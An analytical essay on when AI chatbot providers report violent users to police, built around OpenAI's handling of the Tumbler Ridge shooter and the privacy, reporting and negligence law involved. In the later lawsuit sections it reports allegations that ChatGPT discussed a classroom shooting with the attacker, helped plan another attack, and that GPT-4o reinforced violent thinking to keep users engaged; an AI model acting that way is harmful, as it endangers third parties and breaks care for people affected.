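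Police can also take a person to a hospital for evaluation, as New York troopers did with Payton Gendron. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, called involuntary confinement the most serious loss of liberty a society can impose. Defenders of confinement accept that loss because they expect confinement to prevent harm.

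*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) tested this expectation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there is reported as dangerous, the next available emergency doctor decides whether to hospitalize them. Some doctors hospitalize 64 percent of the people they evaluate and others 93 percent. Patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, so the researchers could compare similar patients seen by doctors who hospitalize more often and less often. The comparison covers only the judgment calls, about 43 percent of cases, in which one doctor would have hospitalized the patient and another would not.

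In those cases hospitalization made things worse. Over the next three months it raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3 percent, and the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 1 percentage point, from a base of 1.1 percent. Hospitalized patients also lost earnings, and more of them turned to homeless shelters, which may explain these increases. They were not significantly more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care afterwards.

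In the decision rule, e was negative for these patients, so no value of p could have justified hospitalizing them as a way to prevent harm. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' own summary, acknowledges that the study covers only one county and includes too few cases reported by police to analyze separately. Ordinary violent charges are also a poor guide to mass killings, which are far too rare to appear in such data. A night in a hospital might still stop an attack planned for the next morning. The finding also doesn't apply to clear cases, which every doctor would hospitalize, or to patients like Terrance Andrews, who was asking for a bed in the same city.

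Finally, monitoring can harm people nobody has reported. Students in Lawrence began asking each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they wrote to their teachers, according to a Washington Post article excerpted by the AI Incident Database. In an older survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by Business Insider, six in ten students who knew their schools monitored them said they did not share their true thoughts online, and 80 percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Nine current and former Lawrence students have sued the district, alleging that Gaggle often intercepted messages asking for help, particularly with mental health, before they could reach teachers, counselors or parents, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). A jury will hear the case in January 2027, according to Schneider's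 *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

The survey shows that monitored students hold back, but not whether those planning violence hold back more or less than the rest. Either way, screening finds fewer attackers if some of them hold back. If a fifth of the future attackers in the chatbot example stopped confiding in it, the first check would find 912 of them instead of 1,140, and the second check could not find the other 228.

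## How AI providers decide when to call the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's screening software flagged the attacker's account eight months before the attack. Employees read the flagged material and then had to decide whether to tell anyone.

### From the flag to the apology

OpenAI has confirmed the automated flag in June 2025, the human review, and the ban without a report to the police. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. It also reported that about a dozen employees then debated what to do, and that some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

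Reports differ on how alarmed those employees were. In the Journal's account, they saw signs of "potential real-world violence". The Next Web (2026) reports that they saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and that the leaders applied a "higher threshold". The employees either disagreed with their leaders about whether violence was imminent, or thought it was only possible and were asking the company to report someone its rule did not cover. Families suing OpenAI allege that its global affairs team blocked the report, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

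The conversations would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published them. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an article about alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT discussed a classroom shooting. If that article is accurate, Van Rootselaar had indicated a kind of place, like a patient who threatens "a school" without saying which. It would still matter whether the reviewers had seen those exchanges in June 2025. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

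After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. The ban had therefore left reviewers unable to follow a user who worried them and who was still using ChatGPT.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people, and at least 25 others were injured. Police found the shooter dead at the school, apparently from a self-inflicted injury. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

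Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the town's mayor and the province's premier that he would apologize. His letter is dated April 23 (Newton, *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*), and a local news site published it the next day, a month after the promise. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote (Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). He did not say whether the reviewers had misapplied the company's rule or the rule itself had been wrong. Premier David Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

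### What the police already knew

O'Leary defended the decision as based on "what we could see at that time". According to the Journal, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI probably didn't know about the guns, and the police didn't know about the violent scenarios that OpenAI had.

A company has good reason to report at a lower level of suspicion than the police need before they act, because an officer can check a referral against existing records without leaving the station. The records might show that officers once took guns out of the person's house, which would make a vague story about a shooting much more worrying. If nothing turns up, the person may never hear about the report.

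The argument depends on when the police visits happened, which the Journal doesn't report, and some may have come after June 2025. A referral might also have led only to an interview and a closed file, as the FBI's tips about Colt Gray did in Georgia. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes families. Those harms are real, and a 13-year-old in Tennessee spent a night in a cell. But they come mostly from what the police do after a referral, and a company can say in its report how weak its evidence is.

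Searching further for a target might not have helped. Van Rootselaar had also made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* describes its setting as a shopping mall. An investigator who took the game as a plan would have expected an attack at a mall, but the attack eight months later was at a school.

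### "Credible and imminent"

A spokeswoman told the Journal that a report to the police would have required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a similar rule in *Helping people when they need it most*. Under that rule, the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team, which may refer a case to the police if it finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

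Neither version requires an identified victim. On paper, this test was broader than California's rule for therapists, because a threat against "people" could meet it. In practice, a threat without details would seldom meet it, because a reviewer will naturally look for a weapon and a workable plan to judge whether the threat is credible, and for a date to judge whether it is imminent.

O'Leary's letter suggests that the reviewers looked for a plan. She wrote that they had found no "credible and imminent planning", but a person can be dangerous for a long time before planning anything. Payton Gendron did not choose the supermarket in Buffalo until months after his remark at school.

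If Mark, the invented warehouse worker, had typed his remark into a chatbot instead of making it to his sister, an OpenAI reviewer would have only the conversation. The detective in his case could call the sister, ask about the rifle and talk to Mark. If Mark had not mentioned the rifle he bought in May, a reviewer looking for a target, a weapon and a date would find none of them and would have no grounds for a referral, and perhaps none for a ban.

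The August rule had another gap, because OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That is sensible for someone who is a danger only to himself, since a police visit can do serious harm. But people who kill strangers are often suicidal too, and a user may talk for weeks about wanting to die and only once about killing others. Whether OpenAI tells the police then depends on whether a reviewer classes the case as suicide or violence.

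### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on February 26, 2026, two days after he and other ministers met with OpenAI. She said the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a referral no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

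OpenAI's April post on community safety describes the whole procedure. Software flags a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, and they can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it up for closer review. A small number of cases get an in-depth investigation, in which staff rate the risk using "structured criteria". If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. In August the company had said that reviewers "may" do so.

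The threshold is therefore worded almost exactly as it was when the company decided not to report Van Rootselaar, but the evidence that can satisfy it has changed. A reviewer may now conclude that violence is imminent even if the user has given no date.

That is possible in principle, because threat assessors infer urgency from last-resort behavior such as giving away a pet, and a user might mention doing so. But neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post lists indicators, so people outside OpenAI don't know whether its reviewers look for them or how many they need to see.

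The company may fear that a published list would teach dangerous users what to leave out. This is a fair reason to keep the exact combination of signs that leads to a call secret, but not to withhold the general categories of signs. Meloy's warning behaviors and Cornell's checklist for schools are both public, and people have still given themselves away, probably because people who leak a plan are rarely trying to evade an assessment.

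OpenAI also no longer seems to use "imminent" to mean soon. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. If that account would now count as showing an imminent risk, the other possible explanation is that today's reviewers would have expected an attack that summer and been wrong about when, which is less likely. Reviewers seem to be asking whether a person is dangerous enough that it would be unsafe to wait, which is a better question for someone who names no date. But a user who reads the published rule will assume that the company calls the police only in an emergency, and that no longer seems to be true.

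Her assurance is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people who gave it knew what the user had gone on to do. It would be more convincing if OpenAI took a few hundred accounts it banned for violent content in 2025, removed anything that identified them, and had reviewers who had never seen them apply the new criteria. This would show whether the reviewers picked out the Tumbler Ridge account and how many other people they would have reported. If they picked out half the accounts, the new rule would mean reporting nearly everyone who worries them.

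O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so this work apparently started before the attack. She did not mention anyone reviewing the accounts that the company had banned under the stricter rule. If the new criteria were in use by the winter, reviewing the June bans would have been a last chance to report Van Rootselaar in time. Any provider that loosens its rule can do the same review, and it will have far fewer banned accounts than users.

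### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also gave no number of users or conversations.

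OpenAI linked to two news reports in support of its claim. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities say that he spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to murder his son, who is eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The farmer's case had an identifiable victim, and cyberstalking normally has one too, so neither example is evidence of how OpenAI handles threats that name nobody.

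The Brazilian case probably isn't one of the 200 either. The farmer was released on August 13, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son, after 54 days in custody. That puts his arrest around June 20, before the quarter began.

The farmer's lawyer says that the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious omission, because the replies can show that a user was writing a story with the chatbot, or that the chatbot steered the conversation towards violence. When the user has named no victim whom the police could interview, the conversation may be the only evidence, and they need both sides of it.

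Even a complete count of referrals would not show whether OpenAI's reviewers are making good decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company refers 200 users to the police, who find real preparations for an attack in 20 cases, and that it bans but does not report another 10 users who were making real preparations. The reviewers would have reported two-thirds of the dangerous users, along with nine harmless people for each one. If the police had found preparations in 2 cases and the reviewers had missed 50, the count would still be 200. The count would also go up if ChatGPT gained users, if the software flagged more conversations, or if reviewers became more nervous, and only some of these changes would make anyone safer.

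OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives exact counts of 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports from the company to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. The periods differ, and emergency requests may involve kidnappings or suicides as well as threats, but comparing the 28 requests with the 200 suggests that OpenAI now contacts the police about possible violence far more often than they come to it in an emergency. Its own criteria for contacting them therefore matter more than its policy on answering requests.

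OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months after that. The report is to include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, also reports the plan, along with new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss and a way for it to end chats that show a fixation on violence.

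The most useful addition would be the number of misses, meaning attackers who had accounts but were not reported to the police, and it may also be the easiest to collect. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account by searching for a name that had become public. It could do the same after every mass attack and report how many attackers had accounts, how many its software had flagged, and how many its reviewers had decided not to refer. The numbers would be small and would omit anyone who used a false name, but outsiders could compare the 200 people the company reported with those it should have reported.

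### How other companies word their rules

Other large technology companies have generally used broader wording than OpenAI and committed themselves to less. In 2025 Meta wrote in its rules on violent content that it worked with law enforcement when it saw "a genuine risk of physical harm or direct threats to public safety". The rule doesn't require a particular victim or use the word "imminent". Its wording would have allowed Meta to report someone like Mohammad Khan, who wrote on Facebook that he would kill people walking their dogs, or someone like Van Rootselaar. But Meta wrote the rule mainly for posts on Facebook and Instagram, which other people can see and report.

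Google's public explanation from the same period covered emergency requests from government agencies for a user's information. Google said that it might comply if it reasonably believed it could "prevent someone from dying or from suffering serious physical harm", and gave bomb threats and school shootings as examples. This standard doesn't require a named victim either. But the passage is about responding to police requests, and the police don't yet know to ask about a user who confides only in a chatbot. Microsoft similarly described its own emergency disclosures as a way to prevent death or serious injury.

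Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. This broad rule did not require a specific target or set a time limit. Anthropic has used its discretion, reporting a Florida woman who wrote about attacking a sheriff's office. Because she named a place, her case gives little indication of when Anthropic would report someone who had not.

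Such broad wording lets a company report a threat with no named target but never requires it to. It doesn't help a worried reviewer decide whether to report, and users can't tell from it what would lead to a report. OpenAI's rule is more useful to both, despite the problem with "imminent", because it commits the company to notifying the police once reviewers reach a certain conclusion. Users can also see from it that leaving out the target won't protect them.

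The older platforms' rules also assume that other users can report a threat, but a chatbot conversation has no other users. On Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, members can report each other, including anyone who frightens them. Gendron kept his diary on a private Discord server that nobody else could read until he invited a few people, about half an hour before he started shooting. A chatbot conversation is private in the same way, with no friends present to take a threat seriously or to laugh it off, as the German students' friends did. Unless the user shows the conversation to somebody, only the provider's software and reviewers can detect a threat, so a vague rule does more harm there than on a platform where other people might call the police themselves.

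## Whether the law obliges or allows AI providers to report

Companies that run chatbots write their own rules about when to call the police, within legal limits. Privacy statutes restrict what a company may reveal about a user, while reporting statutes and negligence law may oblige it to reveal something. The main emergency exceptions in American, Canadian and European privacy law do not require the company to know who is in danger.

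### Emergency disclosure in American law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from revealing their contents. Under one exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), as published by FindLaw, a provider may give the contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury "to any person" requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes people the threat doesn't name.

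The exception used to be narrower. It required a reasonable belief in an "immediate danger", according to the amendment notes in the US Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). In 2002 Congress replaced this with a good-faith belief in a danger of any kind. The provider must still think the report can't wait, but it need not think the attack is near. If a user has bought a rifle, given away his dog and mentioned no date, the police may need to reach him today even if he plans to act in the autumn. OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk is therefore stricter than anything in the act, and the act isn't the reason the company stayed silent in June 2025.

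The act complicates reports to foreign police. It defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so a company that wanted to send a Canadian user's conversations to the RCMP might have to go through the FBI. OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. The user's name and account details have less protection, because a provider may give them to anyone who is not a governmental entity, and foreign police don't meet the act's definition of one.

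Congress also requires a rough check on false alarms. Each year the attorney general must tell two congressional committees how many accounts the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures, and summarize the basis for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges. Some of these cases may not be false alarms, because police can prevent a real attack without charging anyone, but AI companies publish nothing as useful about their own referrals.

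It is unclear whether the act applies to chatbots. OpenAI argued that it does when the company tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations out of public court files. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument. According to Bot Mutiny, she found that OpenAI had not shown either that the act applies to ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to disclosure.

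Both findings fit the act's wording. Congress wrote it for companies that pass messages between people or store files for them. The act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure, and someone who types to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI. It also covers remote storage and processing only when the provider has no authority to read the contents for other purposes, and OpenAI's reviewers read conversations to enforce its rules. But the judge decided only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point in one dispute about sealing. A company with different terms might succeed.

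If the act doesn't apply, providers have more freedom to report. Lee (2026) concludes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that a company can disclose such records at its sole discretion. That conclusion is too broad, because the order concerned documents in a lawsuit, and other privacy laws, including Canada's, still bind the company.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA; Government of Canada, 2000), has two exceptions that could cover a report to the police. One lets a company tell anyone who needs to know about an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of "an individual". The other lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offense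 that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.

The words "an individual" should cover threats against people in general, though a cautious lawyer might doubt it. A man who means to shoot into a crowd threatens every individual in it, and the statute does not require an *identified* individual, whereas the European Court of Human Rights did in *Osman*. The greater difficulty is that a company using the emergency exception must tell the user in writing, "without delay", that it has done so. The letter could reach a dangerous man before the police do, and threat assessors worry about pushing a desperate person into acting.

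The exception for offenses has no such requirement, but it is harder to satisfy. A remark as vague as the one Mark made to his sister is probably not a crime, and a reviewer would struggle to call an attack eight months away "about to be committed". So Canadian law gave OpenAI less room to report in June 2025 than American law did, but it still gave some. If employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, as The Next Web reported, the statute's emergency requirement was met. When O'Leary explained the decision to Canada's government, she cited the company's own threshold.

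In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6(1)(d) provides one when the use is necessary to protect the vital interests of the user "or of another natural person". The preamble treats this basis as a last resort, but it also describes reporting possible crimes or threats to public security as a legitimate interest, which is a separate legal basis. The rules for health data are stricter. A company may use health data to protect someone's life only if the person the data describes cannot consent, or if another exception applies, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. Users who talk about killing people often talk about depression too, so a company has reason to send the police only the passages about violence.

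| Exception | Who must be in danger | How near the danger must be | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | Any person | An emergency that can't wait | American government bodies |
| PIPEDA, emergencies | An individual | An emergency | Anyone who needs to know, with written notice to the user |
| PIPEDA, offenses | Nobody in particular | An offense committed, under way or about to happen | A government institution |
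| GDPR, vital interests | The user or another person | No fixed time, but disclosure must be necessary | Whoever can protect the person |

### The European duty to report suspicions

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all hosting services since February 2024, obliges hosting providers to report suspected crimes "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". A provider that becomes aware of information giving rise to such a suspicion must promptly tell the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have already happened, are happening now or are "likely to take place".

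This rule suits threats with no named target unusually well, because the provider doesn't have to know the victim, the place or the date. A suspicion that an attack is likely is enough. The provider reports to the country where the crime is likely to happen, or where the suspect or the victim is. If it can't identify the country, it can report to the police where it is established or to Europol, the EU's police agency. A company that knows only where the speaker lives therefore has somewhere to report, unlike a Colorado therapist whose patient threatens "a school".

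The duty in Article 18 is much broader than OpenAI's published rule of August 2025. Suppose reviewers read several days of conversations about gun violence from a user in Finland and think he may really attack someone, but find no sign that he will do it soon. OpenAI's rule did not call for a referral in that case, but Article 18 probably would if it covers ChatGPT.

That depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, which the act defines as one that stores information users provide, at their request. Kaun (2026), writing for a campaign group in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues that chatbots "neatly fit this definition" because they store prompts. She cites a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack in long conversations with ChatGPT. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Weighs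 Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that ChatGPT doesn't seem to fit any of the act's three categories, which are services that merely transmit data, services that hold temporary copies of it, and hosts.

According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission called it a "hybrid service", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until about the end of the year to assess and reduce the risks the service creates, including risks to public security. But the designation doesn't settle whether Article 18 applies, because the act does not make clear which of its three categories search engines belong to.

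Lorente and Gardhouse (*Between search and platform*, 2026) argue that search engines are hosts too. They point out that search engines keep users' queries to personalize results, that several passages of the act treat them alongside platforms, and that lawmakers rejected a proposal to give them their own category. If they are right, Article 18 also applies to services designated as search engines.

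A simpler argument is that ChatGPT keeps a history of past conversations, and users who reopen or search it are plainly using stored information. Barata's doubt is strongest for ChatGPT's own answers, which no user provided. But a report under Article 18 would rest mainly on what the user wrote, the part of the conversation that best fits the definition of hosting. It would be harder to argue that the company hosts a temporary chat that the user has asked it not to keep.

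Even if the duty applies, it is unclear exactly when it begins. BSA, the software industry's trade association, complained in *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026) that neither "giving rise to a suspicion" nor "becoming aware" has a clear meaning, and that companies would have to learn the criminal law of 27 countries. It also warned of over-reporting. BSA has an interest in a narrow duty, but the meaning of "aware" matters a great deal for chatbots. If an automated flag makes a company "aware", it might have to report all 1.2 million people whom the first check flagged in the earlier invented example. If awareness requires an employee to have read the conversation, the duty covers a much smaller group, whom someone has already found worrying. Only the second reading is workable. The European Commission gathered views on such questions until January 2026, and according to its *Factual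 Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026), it was still trying to identify which national offenses the article covers.

### Reporting duties elsewhere

American federal law requires online providers to report one kind of crime on their own initiative. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, but need not search for it. Staff can usually recognize such material from the file alone, whereas a remark about killing "people" requires them to judge what the writer means to do.

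In 2015 a bill from the US Senate's intelligence committee would have required any provider that obtained "actual knowledge of any terrorist activity" to tell the authorities, even if the target was unknown. Companies and civil liberties groups objected that the bill did not define terrorist activity and that providers would report innocent people to be safe. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the bill until the committee's leaders removed the reporting requirement.

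In 2021, Canada's government proposed requiring online platforms to notify the RCMP when they had reasonable grounds to suspect that content reflected an imminent risk of serious harm to any person or to property. The proposal excluded private communications, so it would not have covered conversations with a chatbot. After heavy criticism, the government left the requirement out of its 2024 online harms bill. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had written to federal ministers to propose changes to the Criminal Code that would create a "pathway to human accountability" for what AI does. Her proposal addresses liability in general terms and sets no threshold for reporting.

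Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 require AI companies to respond to danger, but neither covers a user's plan to attack strangers. One requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The other requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But it defines these incidents as things that go wrong with a model, such as the theft of its weights or a loss of control over it.

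Germany has a much older duty that applies to everyone. Under section 138 of its Criminal Code, a person who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented, and does not promptly tell the authorities or the intended victim, can go to prison for up to five years. Telling the police is enough, so the person doesn't need to know who the victim is. The duty covers only real plans, which excludes fantasies and most vague remarks. The section applies to individuals, so if it covered a chatbot company's work, the reviewer who read the conversation or the manager who decided against a report would risk prosecution.

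No South Korean statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime, according to a column by the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (정, 2026, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*). A company that reports a user there may have to defend itself under privacy law, and one that doesn't may be sued for negligence.

### Thirty-eight suits in San Francisco, and others in Florida

In California, where OpenAI is based, the question has reached the courts through negligence suits. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the parents of a girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge sued the company in March 2026, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. Families filed seven federal suits on April 29. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been in the building filed more suits, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI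 Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on September 21. In the briefing *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the analyst Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) counts 30 suits on September 2 and lists the province's as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, and the demolition and replacement of the school. According to Jeong, it also wants an order changing how the company handles conversations that suggest violence. On the day the province announced the suit, the attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

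The Florida suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two men. A survivor has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). A widow makes a similar claim over her husband's death. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

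So far judges have decided only procedural questions. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the San Francisco court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. According to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argued that the shooting raised questions about the province's own police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. On December 7 it also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police.

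Judge Corley ruled on sealing between those motions. The order required the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and briefs publicly on December 8, with redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties. The complete logs stayed sealed while the parties argued over them, though some reports, such as Faisal (2026), *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, said the conversations themselves would become public that day. In April, another San Francisco judge refused to dismiss a separate suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but he was rejecting an objection about duplicate lawsuits (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). When the province sued in September, no court had applied *Tarasoff* to an AI company.

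### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

The province's main claim is that OpenAI's leaders refused to tell the police after reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended doing so. To win, it needs an exception to the rule that people generally have no duty to control others or warn about them. The Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that foreseeable harm alone isn't enough, and that a plaintiff must first show a recognized source of duty, such as a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

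OpenAI told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI was arguing both that it is not like a therapist and that even a therapist would have had no duty to warn these victims.

On the first point, the plaintiffs can show some real similarities between OpenAI and a therapist. People confide in ChatGPT for months, the company reads some of what they write to look for danger, and it can cut them off. But a therapist accepts a patient for treatment, works to professional standards, and can ask questions and arrange care. OpenAI's reviewers never spoke to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Precedent doesn't help the plaintiffs much either. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website owed no duty to a user who died after buying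 drugs from someone he had met there, because its features had not created the danger. The families' best answer is that ChatGPT took part in the conversation, which a site that connects two strangers doesn't do.

OpenAI has the stronger argument under existing law. But *Tarasoff* itself extended older cases about infectious patients, and a court could extend the duty again, perhaps only to a company whose own employees have concluded that a user is likely to attack.

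OpenAI's second argument is weaker. The California statute that limits a therapist's duty to reasonably identifiable victims protects only psychotherapists, so OpenAI would have to rely on the earlier court-made rule from *Thompson*. Justice Richardson adopted that rule largely because warning a whole neighborhood would do little good. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain that OpenAI didn't call the police, who could have visited the speaker without knowing the intended victims.

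Richardson had also dismissed that step, saying it would only give the police more files. But he had in mind reports on large numbers of released offenders, while the plaintiffs here describe a report on one person. The police did visit that person's home, though perhaps not until after June 2025.

If a court required identifiable victims, the result would depend on what the conversations contained. Talk of shootings in general would fail under *Thompson*, and the Colorado judge who dismissed the suit against John Hinckley's psychiatrist would also have asked for a specific threat. If the user talked of attacking a school and OpenAI could tell roughly where the user lived, "a moment's reflection" would have suggested which school was meant, because Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 people and one secondary school. The school's students and staff would be a small enough group under *Maas*, where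 "neighbor" was enough to identify the residents of an apartment building. Under *Volk*, the plaintiffs would need to show only that someone was foreseeably in danger, but *Volk* applies to clinicians with continuing patients, so they would again have to argue about OpenAI's relationship with the user.

If the judge sends the cases to British Columbia, the legal starting point will change. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people hurt by a drunk guest. It said other situations could create such a duty, including running a business with implied responsibilities to the public, such as a bar. A bar that keeps serving a drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit. The plaintiffs could argue that a company selling a chatbot is more like a bar than a party host. Canadian law also more readily recognizes a duty to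 members of a group. In 1998 an Ontario judge held the Toronto police liable to a woman for not warning her about a serial rapist who attacked women in apartments with balconies in one part of the city, even though no one could have known beforehand which of them he would choose.

### A task OpenAI took on

The plaintiffs' second argument doesn't depend on any resemblance to therapy. Under a rule American courts call negligent undertaking, a person who takes on a task that protects others must do it carefully. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly.

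The rule has a limit that weakens the plaintiffs' case. Doing a task badly usually creates liability only if it leaves people worse off than if nobody had tried, if the person doing it took over a duty that someone else owed the victims, or if somebody relied on the task being done. No one in Tumbler Ridge seems to have relied on OpenAI. The police had never heard of the account, so they can't have relaxed because they trusted OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI also made its best-known public promise, the post about referring users who plan to hurt others, two months after it decided not to report this user.

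The plaintiffs would do better to argue that the ban left people worse off, because it ended conversations reviewers had been watching while the user carried on with another account. But the rule requires comparing that outcome with what would have happened without any review, and in that case the first account would have continued with nobody watching it. The claim might still cover later events, because by the autumn OpenAI had publicly described how it handled violent users and was still missing the second account. The province's separate claim about that account treats ChatGPT like a car lent to a driver known to be dangerous. It requires that the company knew, or had reason to know, whom it was supplying, and Bond reports OpenAI's statement that it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

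### A defective product

The design claims do not depend on whether the victims could be identified. The plaintiffs say that GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, accepted and reinforced violent thinking to keep users engaged, when it should have refused. California has allowed bystanders to sue the makers of defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), and a carmaker can be liable without having known which pedestrian a faulty car would hit. Justice Tobriner used almost the same comparison in *Tarasoff*.

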